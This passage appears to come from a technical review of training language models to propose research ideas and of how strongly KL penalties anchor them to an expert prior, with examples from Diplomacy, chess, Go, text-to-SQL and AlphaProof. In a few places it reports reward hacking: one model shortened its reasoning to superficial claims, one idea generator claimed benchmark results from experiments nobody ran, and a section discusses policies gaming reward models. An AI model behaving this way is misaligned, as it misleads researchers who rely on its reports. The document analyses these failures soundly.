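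Other tests were also inconclusive. On 1,750 pairs that Wen and colleagues had collected, the model trained with imitation scored 61.8% and the one trained without it scored 65.9%. On the 705 pairs from other fields, the model trained with imitation scored higher, at 48.4% against 46.0%. The model seems to have learned how researchers argue from imitation and which method tends to win from the outcome labels.

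Imitation also did not guarantee that the reasoning would stay good. A model trained with a different variant of GRPO after the same imitation stage gradually shortened its reasoning to superficial claims, such as that one idea was more recent, even though the descriptions contained no dates. It scored the same 71.4% overall.

### What a citation measures

A citation is a researcher's choice, but citation counts also partly reflect results, because researchers tend to adopt and build on methods that work. The counts also depend on how many people work on a topic, which has little to do with how good a particular idea was.

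In a revision that uses citation counts from July 2026, Tong and colleagues report that their larger Qwen3 judge, with 30 billion parameters, picked the more-cited of two papers 69.7% of the time before training and 82.7% after. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested without this training, scored 81.6%. On papers from 2025, published after the training data ended, the judge improved from 71.7% to 83.1%.

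Several of their other tests help separate the ingredients. One used pairs of papers linked to the same computer science professor, from the same quarter and subfield. Training still raised accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these pairs and on a set matched closely by topic, so the judge had learned more than which authors are famous. Another test used submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and asked which of two papers its reviewers had rated higher. A judge trained only on citations got 88.5% right, so most of what it learned about citations must overlap with reviewers' opinions. The pairs were easy, though, because they came from the best-rated and worst-rated tenths of submissions. The judge also predicted online attention with 86.3% accuracy.

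Physics supplied 83% of the training pairs. The judge was less useful in biology, which supplied none. Its accuracy on 160 pairs of biology preprints rose only from 65.0% to 70.6%.

Kale and colleagues criticise this set-up because the two papers in a pair pursue different goals, so a judge can rely on topic popularity or on how an abstract phrases its results. Those results are part of the outcome the judge is supposed to forecast, and an untried idea would have none. To avoid this, Kale and colleagues used a language model to extract each paper's research goal and a description of its idea, and told it to leave out results.

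Topic still mattered a great deal. A simple classifier that used only the words in the research goal put 34.5% of papers in the right citation class, where guessing would get about 20%. Adding the words of the idea raised that to 36.2%. The reward model, a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B that reads both, reached 48.0% and was within one class of the truth for 90.6% of papers. GPT-5, without training on this task, reached 27.7%, less than the word-based classifier. If the goal alone predicts so much, the reward model's accuracy overstates how well it can tell good ideas from bad ones for the same goal, which is the comparison that matters for generating ideas.

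### Rewarding ideas that a judge prefers

Tong and colleagues used their smaller judge, with 4 billion parameters, to train a model that proposes research ideas. Each prompt contained the title and abstract of one of 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 and asked for a follow-up. The model wrote eight proposals per prompt, and the judge rewarded each one for the comparisons it won against the other seven.

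Given a seed paper on whether reinforcement learning can take a language model beyond its starting point, the trained model proposed a bonus for attempts that leave the base model's usual paths but still look promising. Highly cited seed papers bring in some expert judgment, because the research community has already decided that they deserve a follow-up, but the model was never trained to imitate researchers.

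To test the result, three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on whether the trained or the untrained model proposed the better idea. The trained version of the larger proposer, which has 30 billion parameters, won 81.5% of 200 comparisons, and 83.0% when the seed papers came from later in the year.

As a control, Tong and colleagues repeated the training with the judge as it was before it was trained on citation data, when it picked the more-cited paper only 58.1% of the time. The resulting ideas beat the untrained model's ideas 73.0% of the time, or 70.5% on the later papers. An even contest would give 50%, so the control reproduced 23 of the 31.5 points of improvement on the first set and 20.5 of 33 on the later papers. Most of the gain therefore came from learning to write ideas that language models rate highly, and the remaining 8.5 and 12.5 points are the best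 estimate of what the 720,341 citation labels added.

The trained model also won 54.2% of its comparisons with ideas from the three stronger models, up from 30.3% before training. It beat GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 but won only 43.0% against Gemini 3 Pro. These three models also voted on the winners.

### Imitating published ideas before learning from citations

Kale and colleagues' system comes closest to the full combination of imitation, reward and anchor. They trained the reward model on one half of their papers and the idea generator on the other half, so that the generator would not train on ideas the reward model had memorised.

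In the imitation stage, Qwen3-8B learned from 34,990 examples to produce the published idea when given the research goal. In the reinforcement stage, it wrote four ideas for each goal, and the reward model assigned each idea to a citation class worth between 0 and 5 points. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, then raised the probability of the better ideas in each group of four, with β set to 0.01.

Kale and colleagues balanced their sample across the five citation classes, so about a fifth of the ideas the model learned to imitate (7,239) came from papers that hardly anyone had cited. Training gave these ideas the same weight as the most successful ones. The expert prior therefore reflects what researchers publish, including much that other researchers ignored.

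For testing, three OpenAI models compared each generated idea with the one researchers had published for the same goal and judged whether the generated idea was impactful by comparison. The figures are the percentage of 7,472 goals for which the answer was yes.

| Evaluator | Untrained | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66 | 27.30 | 50.58 |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60 | 59.53 | 81.80 |
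| GPT-5.1 | 3.45 | 4.80 | 19.90 |
| Majority vote | 30.66 | 26.61 | 51.66 |

All three evaluators rated the ideas higher after reinforcement learning. The majority vote rated them worse after imitation, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1 both scored the imitation model above the untrained one. The majority vote nearly reproduces GPT-4o's figures, because GPT-4.1 approves ideas so often and GPT-5.1 so rarely that GPT-4o's rating usually decides the result. The apparent harm from imitation therefore depends on GPT-4o alone, the oldest of the three evaluators. The evaluators' approval rates for the same ideas from the untrained model also differ about fifteenfold, so the absolute rates are close to meaningless.

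Kale and colleagues also report a score that gives more weight to beating a highly cited idea, but the reported scores don't match their definition. With the weights they describe, the 3,860 successes after reinforcement learning should give an average score of at least 0.93 per goal, even if every success came against the least-cited ideas available. They report 0.763, so the unweighted rates are safer to use.

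They justify the imitation stage by citing the difficulty of starting reinforcement learning from a weak policy, but their main text and settings tables include no run that skips imitation or uses another value of β. The rise from 26.61% to 51.66% therefore shows that reinforcement learning helped after imitation, but not whether the untrained model would have reached the same score with reinforcement learning alone. The experiment also doesn't settle the wider dispute over whether demonstrations help in general.

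A rough calculation suggests that an anchor weight of 0.01 is loose. Moving an idea up one citation class earns 1.25 points, which offsets the penalty for 125 nats of divergence. Over a description of 250 tokens (word fragments), that is half a nat per token, so each token could on average be about 1.6 times as likely under the new policy as under the anchor. The calculation is approximate because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Still, the penalty leaves plenty of room to change what an idea is about, and mainly prevents text to which the imitation model assigns very low probability.

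In one example from Kale and colleagues, the research goal was to detect fake faces presented to a recognition system. The reinforcement-trained model proposed a named architecture with several named modules and claimed that it achieves state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets, though nobody had run the experiment. The evaluator still judged the idea impactful and praised its specificity. The untrained model's idea for the same goal was vaguer and claimed no benchmark results.

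### Learning one researcher's preferences

Gu and colleagues took precautions against that kind of claim. Their system starts from 400 real requests submitted to a service called Hypogenic AI. Five language models each wrote one idea per request, and five raters scored all 2,000 ideas. The human raters gave each idea a number from −2 to 2, while the language-model raters (GPT-5.6 Terra, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) scored it on qualities such as novelty and feasibility.

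Each rater's scores trained one reward model, and each reward model then trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with GRPO. The copies had not been trained to imitate any researcher, and β was zero, so nothing in the objective held them near their starting point. Training relied on other safeguards. Before scoring, a frozen language model rewrote each idea in plain language so that confident wording could not earn a higher score. A second frozen model graded the idea for faithfulness to the literature, novelty, feasibility, significance and coherence, and could subtract up to one point for each. An idea that presented expected results as findings lost points for faithfulness. Excessive length and the wrong format were also penalized.

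Gu and colleagues tested these parts by removing them one at a time and having GPT-5.6 Terra choose between the reduced system's ideas and the full system's on 76 requests. Terra preferred the full system 69 times when the quality grader was removed, 51 times when the learned taste model was removed, and 45 times when the neutral rewriting was removed. Without the grader's penalties, the policy was still optimized against a reward model trained on Terra's own ratings, yet Terra usually preferred the full system's ideas. As in the control by Tong and colleagues, general-purpose judgment from a language model contributed more than the labels the system was built around. Since β was zero for all five raters, the experiment can't show whether an anchor would have prevented this failure.

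Personal taste made a measurable difference. Gu and colleagues gave each of the three language models a choice between ideas from a policy trained for it and ideas from a policy trained for another model. The models chose the ideas from their own policies between 63.3% and 96.7% of the time.

The two PhD researchers each did a blind comparison of ideas from their own policy with ideas from GPT-4.1. One preferred their own policy's idea in 19 of 30 pairs and the other in 17. Random choices would give 19 or more about 10% of the time, and 17 or more about 30% of the time. GPT-4.1 was also a weak baseline, given that the newer GPT-5.6 Terra was available as a rater.

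### Language models as judges of research

Those 60 choices are the only human evaluations of a trained idea generator in the three studies that built one. Language models made all the other comparisons. Tong and colleagues checked their panel of three models against real citation counts, and its majority vote picked the more-cited paper 84.4% of the time. But that check used finished papers by human authors, while the panel had to compare untested ideas generated by machines. During the test, the panel also answered the same question that the reward model had answered during training, which was which of two abstracts would collect more citations. If the panel and the reward model shared a bias, such as one toward technical detail, ideas that fit the bias would be counted as showing better research taste.

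Gu and colleagues' reward models help show how far language models share researchers' preferences. They trained each one on a single rater's ratings and used it to predict every other rater's choices on pairs of ideas from 80 requests kept out of training. The reward model trained on Claude Haiku's ratings agreed with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 91.3% of pairs, but with the two PhD researchers on 54.4% and 45.8%, which is no better than guessing. A reward model trained on either researcher's ratings agreed with the other researcher on about 75%. Models trained on Terra's ratings agreed with the researchers somewhat more often than the Haiku-trained model did, at 67.1% and 62.0%.

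Two people are a small sample, and the reward models trained on language models' ratings also had a literature review that the others lacked. Even so, the pattern suggests that adding language models to a panel may add fewer independent opinions than votes. It also weakens the case for using a majority of three models to represent the research community.

The obvious remedy is to carry out the ideas, but that is expensive. As a partial substitute, Wen and colleagues tested their fine-tuned model on 35 ideas, some written by an AI system, that researchers had implemented for an earlier study without publishing the projects. The model predicted the results with 63.6% accuracy, compared with 77.0% on published methods. Tong, Kale, Gu and their colleagues did not run any of the experiments their generators proposed.

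## How strongly to hold a model to the expert prior

None of the teams in the last section tried to measure how strongly a model should be held to the expert prior. So the best measurements come from games, where it is easy to get results for many settings, and from maths and programming tasks, where a program can check each answer.

### What a value of β means

The penalized objective subtracts β units of reward for each nat of distance from the anchor. Moving a further nat away improves the objective only if it raises the expected reward by more than β.

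The penalty also limits the policy's total divergence from the expert prior. Staying at the prior incurs no penalty, so the best policy must gain at least as much reward as it loses in penalties, and its divergence can't exceed that gain divided by β. With the original success chances in the battery example, no policy can beat the expert prior's reward by more than 0.355, so the best policy's divergence is at most 7.1 nats at β = 0.05 and 1.8 nats at β = 0.2.

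The effect of β depends on the scale of the rewards. A β of 0.05 is strict if rewards differ by 0.01 and lax if they differ by 5. GRPO divides rewards by the standard deviation of their group, which has the same effect as multiplying β by that standard deviation. If one proposal in eight succeeds, the standard deviation is 0.33 and a β of 0.01 acts like 0.0033. If a reward model gives eight proposals nearly equal scores, with a standard deviation of 0.02, the same β acts like 0.0002. The anchor to the expert prior is therefore weakest when the reward model's scores barely differ.

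The code can further weaken the penalty that holds the model to the expert prior. Training programs estimate the divergence from the logarithm of the ratio between a token's new probability and its reference probability, and they often cap that logarithm to avoid numerical overflow. Beyond the cap the penalty's gradient is zero, so it no longer pulls the token's probability back toward the reference. In *Dropout-GRPO*, Jung (2026) reports that a few such tokens kept drifting and eventually pulled the whole policy with them. Jung's remedy was to extend the penalty linearly beyond the cap.

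### Four ways to limit the distance

The simplest method is to fix β for the whole run. This sets the penalty per unit of divergence, but how far the policy moves from the expert prior still depends on how much reward is available. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β could end at quite different divergences, which made the runs hard to compare. For some experiments they instead chose a target divergence and used a feedback rule that raised β slightly when the policy was above the target and lowered it slightly when the policy was below.

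A target divergence is risky if the rewards are mostly noise. With a fixed β, the policy moves away from the expert prior only as far as the apparent gain in reward outweighs the divergence penalty. A feedback rule keeps lowering β until the policy reaches the target divergence, even if doing so brings no real improvement.

Early stopping drops the penalty and ends training when the divergence reaches a limit. This differs from a penalty that ends at the same divergence, because ordinary policy-gradient training moves first toward good options that the policy already tries often. Under the KL penalty's best policy, the log-odds of the ceramic (C) against the liquid electrolyte (A) rise four times as much as those of the polymer (B), in line with their rewards. In the first steps of unpenalized training, they rise only about 1.1 times as much. Stopping early therefore tends to favour the option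 that experts already liked.

Best-of-n selection leaves the model alone. It draws n ideas from the expert prior, scores them all and keeps the best. If no two ideas have the same score, we can describe each one by the fraction u of the prior's ideas that score below it. The best of n has that rank with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, relative to the prior, so the divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln u. The average of ln u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives

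D = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

Ties make the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper limit. The table also gives the chance of selecting the ceramic, assuming the judge always ranks it first.

| n | Most the selection can diverge from the prior (nats) | Chance of picking the ceramic if its prior is 5% | Same, if its prior is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 19% | 0.0004% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 56% | 0.0016% |
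| 100 | 3.62 | 99% | 0.01% |

Best-of-n can make an idea at most n times as likely as it was under the expert prior. This limits how far a faulty judge can move the model from the prior, but it also means that selection can do little for good ideas the prior almost never proposes.

### Diplomacy with a fixed anchor

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They all reveal their orders at the same time, and a player who never cooperates seldom does well. In the "no-press" version, players can't talk, so they have to cooperate through their moves.

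In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) started from an imitation policy trained on human games. On each turn, their algorithm piKL takes up to 30 of the most likely actions for each player from that policy. It then simulates many rounds in which all seven players choose at once. A second network, also trained on human games, estimates the value of each resulting position. Each player shifts toward actions that have done well, subject to a penalty of λ times the KL divergence from the imitation policy, where λ is the anchor strength β. After many rounds, a player's policy approaches the tilted prior, with each action's average value as its reward.

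They measured how often each version predicted the order a person gave, using 226 games kept out of training. Each version also played 700 games against six copies of the imitation policy. The score is a share of the game, so seven equal players would get 14.3% each.

| Anchor strength λ | Prediction of human moves | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite (imitation policy alone) | High | Low |
| 0.1 | About the same as the imitation policy | 1.4 times the imitation policy's |
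| 0.001 | About 6% better than search with no anchor | About 5% better than search with no anchor |
| 0 (search with no anchor) | Low | High |

At λ = 0.1 the program became stronger without becoming less human-like. At λ = 0.001 it gained far more strength, but Jacob and colleagues claim "no cost at all to prediction accuracy" only for the smaller improvement, which implies that the stronger version predicted human moves less accurately. Removing the anchor made the program both weaker and less human-like.

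It is surprising that an anchor of λ = 0.001 had any effect. By the overtaking rule, a move with an expected score 0.01 higher can then overcome prior odds of about 22,000 to 1, compared with 1.1 to 1 at λ = 0.1. The weaker anchor therefore mostly affects choices between moves of nearly equal estimated value. Such choices may be common, and the estimates come from an imperfect network, so following human habit there could well be worth a few percent.

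The advantage over unanchored search was smaller in a mixed pool of eight programs. Jacob and colleagues report an average score of 32.9% for the version with λ = 0.001 and 31.3% for a similar program without an anchor, each with a standard error of 0.7 points. The 1.6-point gap is only about 1.6 times its standard error.

Two features of the Diplomacy experiment limit what these results imply for research. Some of the benefit probably came from predicting the other players, since the anchor applied to all seven players, and a laboratory choosing a battery material has no opponents to predict. The search also considered only actions that the imitation policy had proposed, even with λ at zero, so the experiment shows how to choose among options people consider but not how to find ones they overlook.

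### Moving toward experts by leaving the imitation policy

Jacob and colleagues also varied the strength of the anchor in chess and Go, using Monte Carlo tree search, which explores continuations and searches the promising ones more. The setting c_puct controls how strongly the search favours moves that the imitation policy rates as likely. The table shows the percentage of human moves that each version predicted correctly.

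| Players predicted | Imitation policy alone | c_puct 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, rated about 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Chess, rated about 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

As the anchor to the imitation policy weakened, predictions of human moves improved and then got worse. The best setting was looser for stronger chess players than for weaker ones, presumably because stronger players plan further ahead. At some settings, the model won more than 90% of games against the imitation policy and still predicted human moves better than that policy did.

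An imitation policy is thus an imperfect copy of the experts, and a model that moves away from it can become more like them. If good researchers also think several steps ahead in ways that a network doesn't learn from their recorded choices, holding a model very close to the imitation policy would preserve the policy's mistakes as well as the researchers' judgment. Nobody has run the equivalent test on research decisions.

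### Diplodocus and a range of anchor strengths

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, replaced the single λ with a probability distribution. In each simulated round, every player draws a λ at random, to represent uncertainty about whether that player follows human habits or calculates its best move. Their agent, Diplodocus, draws each player's λ from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 with equal probability, but picks its own move with λ = 0.0001. On the opening turn it uses 0.01 to make its openings more varied and more like human ones.

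Separating the two uses of the anchor is clever because a strong anchor helps predict what people will do, while a weak one helps choose a good reply. A similar split arises in research when the reward is citations, because a model must forecast what other researchers will value before it can decide what to propose.

Diplodocus also trained by playing against itself, with the human anchor fixed throughout. Bakhtin and colleagues trained two versions: Diplodocus-Low, which drew λ from 0.0001 and 0.1 during training, and Diplodocus-High, which drew it from 0.01 and 0.1. Both played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was present but not which player it was. Elo ratings also account for opponents' strength, and the ranks cover the 43 participants who played at least five games.

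| Agent | Role of human games in training | Rank | Elo | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Standing anchor | 1 | 181 | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Standing anchor, with a much weaker setting mixed in | 3 | 152 | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Opponents copy people; the agent itself has no anchor | 6 | 119 | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | None | 32 | −20 | 13% ± 3% |

A human player came second, with an average of 25% over 13 games. Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the error margins are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best people, or even that it clearly beats BRBot. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each picked a Diplodocus agent as the strongest.

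The tests between programs gave clearer results. In a mixed population, Diplodocus-Low scored 29% and Diplodocus-High 28%, against 18% for BRBot, each with a standard error of one point. DNVI, which started from the imitation policy and then trained without an anchor, scored 15%. This was barely ahead of DORA, which started from random weights and scored 13%. DNVI also drifted away from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well. Starting from human play therefore gave little lasting benefit on its own in this game. However, DNVI also used a different search method from Diplodocus, so the anchor may not explain the whole gap.

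### Anchors that weaken or disappear

Several recipes published in 2025 for training reasoning models left out the KL term. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names DAPO and SimpleTIR as examples and gives exploration as the reason. Ziegler and colleagues used a KL term partly to keep the policy where their reward model was reliable. That reason doesn't apply when a program checks maths answers, because the program is just as reliable when the solution is strange. Leaving the term out also saves computation, because the reference model no longer has to process every sampled answer.

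Other developers use the anchor early in training and then remove it. In *RETOOLSQL*, Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) trained language models to turn questions into SQL database queries. In one comparison on a small model, they set β to 0.005 for the first 40 training steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that. Accuracy was 2.09 percentage points higher than in a run with no penalty, or about 32 more correct answers if they used their usual test of 1,534 questions.

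The two runs also differed in entropy, a measure of how varied the model's choices are. Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10 within 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the schedule, entropy fell only to 0.20, and the model was still improving after step 100. This is decent evidence that an early anchor can help, but Kakkar and colleagues did not include a run with a constant β, so the comparison can't show that removing the anchor helped. Their anchor was also the model's own starting point, which carried no special human expertise.

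Jung lowers β in proportion to the learning rate, the size of each training step, which shrinks toward the end of the run. Jung argues that the penalty pulls in the same direction at every step, so the policy eventually gets stuck where the penalty and the rewards balance. But that balance point is the best policy under the chosen β, so a smaller learning rate doesn't create the problem. Lowering β changes the objective by weakening the penalty, which may be what a developer wants. None of the runs Jung compares isolates the effect of lowering β, and the training also replaced the reference policy every 500 steps.

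Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, also reduce their KL weight to zero, but they test a separate anchor that pulls the model toward a verified solution to each problem, strongly at first and less strongly later. On a set of school maths problems, this anchor added 3.03 points of accuracy when the model made two attempts per problem, and 0.08, 0.52 and 0.33 points with four, six and eight attempts. They describe the last gain as comparable to random variation between runs. Outside guidance thus helped most when the model had little feedback of its own, which is the usual situation in research. However, these solutions were known to be correct, unlike expert choices of research direction.

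### Penalizing changes only among correct answers

A developer can narrow what the anchor covers instead of weakening it. When answers are either right or wrong, the KL divergence between the policy and the reference splits into three parts. The first penalizes changes in the total probability of being right, the second penalizes changes in how the policy divides its probability among right answers, and the third does the same for wrong answers. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization* introduces correctness-conditioned KL (CoKL), which keeps only the second part.

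Suppose the expert prior gave 70% to the polymer, 25% to the ceramic and 5% to the liquid electrolyte, and the laboratory then finds that the first two work and the electrolyte doesn't. CoKL lets the electrolyte's share fall to zero without penalty and keeps the other two at their original ratio of 2.8 to one, which gives 74% for the polymer and 26% for the ceramic. It therefore preserves the experts' preferences among successes, including their lower weight on the ceramic. If a fourth direction that no expert had tried also worked, moving half the probability of success onto it would add a divergence of only 0.69 nats (the logarithm of two). The divergence stays finite because the reference distribution is its first argument, and it would be infinite if the order were reversed.

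An ordinary KL penalty keeps the best policy below perfect accuracy whenever the reference makes mistakes. With the usual penalty, KL(policy‖reference) weighted by β, the best policy's log-odds of a correct answer equal the reference's log-odds plus 1/β. If the reference is correct 10% of the time, the best policy is correct 23% of the time at β = 1, 94% at β = 0.2 and over 99.9% at β = 0.1. If the reference is correct one time in a million, the best policy reaches only 2% at β = 0.1. The shortfall is therefore trivial in most practical settings but severe where the reference almost never answers correctly. The formula assumes that the network can move probability exactly where it is needed.

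In the main experiment, Qwen3 models trained on maths and then on general chat. For maths, 100 in the table is the score before chat training and 0 is the score after chat training with no penalty. For chat, 0 is the score before chat training and 100 is the score after chat training with no penalty.

| Penalty during chat training | Maths, 1.7B model | Chat, 1.7B model | Maths, 4B model | Chat, 4B model |
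|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Full KL, policy first | 26 | 102 | −340 | 78 |
| Full KL, reference first | 73 | 98 | 45 | 102 |
| CoKL | 75 | 101 | 46 | 104 |

CoKL did best overall, but most of the improvement came from putting the reference first, and restricting the penalty to right answers added only a little. The policy-first penalty left the 4-billion-parameter model worse at maths than no penalty. A strong β of 10 held back learning in chat, while 0.1 allowed more forgetting, so CoKL still needs tuning. It also requires knowing which answers are right, which in research is usually possible only after the project is finished.

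### Should the anchor start strong and end weak?

One reason to hold a model close to the expert prior early in training is that early rewards are too few and too noisy to justify departing from the experts' judgment. The text-to-SQL result and the verified-solution anchor both support this, at least where the reference is a reasonable starting point.

Lowering β, the weight on the expert prior, during training makes sense only if new results keep adding evidence. When Tong and colleagues trained their idea-proposer, the judge had already finished training, so its scores reflected no more evidence at the last update than at the first. Because 1/β acts like a count of independent results, β should fall as results come in. The number of training steps is a poor substitute for that count.

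Third, a lasting anchor keeps a good policy from improving. The log-odds formula suggests that this effect is tiny at the values of β that language-model developers usually choose, except where experts almost never pick the right answer. Where experts have such a blind spot, a strong early anchor can also do harm. If training first concentrates the policy on directions that experts like, the policy may rarely sample the ceramic by the time β falls, so weakening the penalty then makes little difference.

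Finally, an early anchor would be enough only if its benefits lasted after it was removed. Entropy in the text-to-SQL run kept falling, though more slowly, and DNVI stopped playing like a human even though it started from human play. Diplodocus avoided this problem by keeping its anchor throughout training and using a weak one only when it played.

The most serious objection to removing the anchor late in training is that the policy may game the reward model. By then, the policy has had the longest time to find ideas that the reward model overrates, and it may be far from the examples on which that model learned, so the anchor matters most. The SQL and maths experiments don't resolve this objection, because their rewards come mostly from checking answers, which leaves less to exploit. Where the reward is a prediction of citations or success, weakening the anchor late in training is reasonable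 only if the reward model is continually corrected with results from completed projects.

### Setting β when results are few

Jacob and colleagues could play 700 games for each setting of λ, but a laboratory that finishes one project every two years can't test many values of β. A value from another field won't transfer either, because the best β depends on the reward scale and on how good the expert prior is.

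β also takes no account of the number of trials, which matters when there are so few results. Suppose the laboratory knows from experience that A succeeds 20% of the time and B 30%, and it tries the ceramic once and succeeds. Taken at face value, the ceramic's success rate is 100%, and at β = 0.2 the best policy would choose it 71% of the time. If fifty trials had instead shown its true rate of 60%, the best policy at the same β would choose it only 25% of the time. For the ceramic to overtake A on its true rate, β has to be below 0.15, but to keep a single lucky success from putting the ceramic ahead of A, β has to be above 0.30.

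The laboratory could pull scores based on few trials toward the average by adding four imaginary trials of the ceramic, with a 25% success rate, roughly that of an average project. One success in one real trial then gives an estimated success rate of 40%, and 30 successes in 50 trials give 57%. At β = 0.1, the best policy chooses the ceramic 21% of the time after the single success and 60% of the time after the fifty trials. The number of imaginary trials should depend on how much success rates vary between directions, which the laboratory can estimate from its past projects.

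Once the estimates account for noise, the head of the laboratory can use the overtaking rule to choose β by saying how much better the ceramic would have to be before she preferred it to the favourite. The experts' odds for A over C are 14 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 14 is 2.64. If she would switch for an advantage of 30 percentage points, β is 0.30/2.64, or about 0.11. Asking her the same question about several pairs of directions would show whether any single value of β fits her answers.

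## Expert iteration and reference models that move

In the battery laboratory, β limits how far the policy can move from a fixed set of expert choices. A developer can also let the reference improve. In expert iteration, a search finds better choices than the current policy would make, and the policy learns to imitate them. In reference resets, a related method, the developer keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the reference with the current policy.

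### Imitating an expert that keeps improving

Anthony and colleagues pair a slow planner, which they call the expert, with a fast neural network. Their loop has five steps.

1. Start with a policy, which need not come from imitating people.
2. Let the policy play against itself and collect positions from those games.
3. In each position, run a tree search that uses the policy to decide which continuations to examine. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks a better move than the policy's first guess.
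4. Train the policy to imitate the search.
5. Build a new search around the improved policy and return to step 2.

Step 4 is ordinary imitation. In the board game Hex, the network learned to match the share of the search spent on each move, so it learned about good alternatives as well as the top move. The final program beat MoHex 1.0, a former Computer Olympiad champion. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human games, uses much the same loop.

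If the expert never improves, expert iteration reduces to DAgger, an older method in which a fixed expert labels the situations the learner reaches. DAgger addresses a model's drift into situations the demonstrations don't cover, but the learner can't be expected to do much better than its expert. Unlike a KL penalty toward a fixed reference, expert iteration preserves human choices only as long as the searches keep confirming them.

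### Keeping the answers that check out

With language models, the search can be as simple as sampling. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks them, and the model trains on those that pass. Then the cycle repeats. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), from 2022, is the best-known early version.

Training on the answers that pass multiplies each option's probability by its chance of passing, then rescales. The table applies this to the battery laboratory, with the expert prior of 70%, 25% and 5% and success chances of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6. It assumes unlimited projects in each round.

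| Round | A (liquid) | B (polymer) | C (ceramic) | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert prior | 70% | 25% | 5% | 24.5% |
| 1 | 57% | 31% | 12% | 28% |
| 2 | 41% | 33% | 26% | 34% |
| 4 | 12% | 21% | 67% | 49% |

The first round gives the Bayesian posterior from earlier, in which the reward was the logarithm of the chance of success and β was 1. Each later round updates again on new results.

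The loop can do harm when there are few projects. Only 3% of projects in the first round would succeed with the ceramic, so a laboratory that ran ten projects would have a 74% chance of keeping no ceramic successes. The policy would then train only on successes with the other two materials and learn to avoid the ceramic altogether.

The check also has to separate good reasoning from luck. Wen and colleagues ran one round of this kind when they tried, unsuccessfully, to train GPT-4.1 on its own explanations. When there are only two methods to choose between, a worthless explanation still comes with the right answer about half the time.

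### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. The state is what remains to be proved, and an action is a tactic, a command that moves the proof forward. A network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps are left.

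AlphaProof drew heavily on human mathematics. The network first trained on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, a public Lean library. People also supplied about a million problems in ordinary language, which a version of Google's Gemini model translated into some 80 million Lean statements, producing many versions of each.

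The translator learned partly through a STaR-style loop. It wrote translations of problems that experts had already translated, and a small version of AlphaProof tried to prove each one equivalent to the expert's version. Training on the successes helped expand the set of training examples from about 7,000 to 70,000.

For each statement, the system randomly chose whether to try to prove or disprove it, then ran a tree search to find a proof. Lean verified the results, and the network trained to predict only the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs. Mistranslated problems were still useful, because Lean checks the statement as written, so a proof can be valid even if the statement doesn't match the original problem.

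The search treats the network's preferences as a prior that, unlike an anchor with a fixed β, weakens as evidence accumulates. At each state it favours the tactic a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c π(a) √N / (n(a) + 1),

where Q(a) is the tactic's estimated value on a scale from 0 to 1, π(a) is the network's probability for it after a temperature adjustment, n(a) is the number of times the search has tried it, and N is the number of tries across all tactics. With c at 1, a tactic that has a 5% prior and no tries gets a bonus of 0.5 after 100 tries of the others. Once the search has tried it nine times, the bonus is about 0.05 and the estimated value mostly decides.

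Every training batch also contained 10% human proof steps from Mathlib, with the other 90% taken from the system's own proofs. The human steps act as a mild penalty on KL(human ‖ model), which mainly discourages the model from giving low probability to steps people take. If both sources covered the same state, the best fit would be a mixture of 10% human choices and 90% search choices, so a tactic that no person had used could receive up to 90% of the probability. The main results don't isolate how much the human share contributed.

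Hubert and colleagues tested AlphaProof on past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), excluding geometry, and on problems from the Putnam, an undergraduate competition. The table shows the percentage it solved with different amounts of computing per problem, measured on TPUs, Google's AI chips.

| Computing per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes of search | 33.2 | 27.9 |
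| 12 TPU-hours of search | 43.7 | 39.4 |
| 50 TPU-days, with further training | 53.9 | 45.5 |
| 500 TPU-days, with further training | 58.3 | 56.1 |

The strongest earlier system in the comparison solved 5.3% of the Putnam problems. The last two rows come from running the whole loop again on one hard problem at a time. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of variants of that problem, such as simpler or more general versions, and AlphaProof trained on them until it could prove the original or ran out of time.

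The main loop also trained the network to solve problems with less search. The final version solved about 30% of the IMO problems with only 300 search steps, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps.

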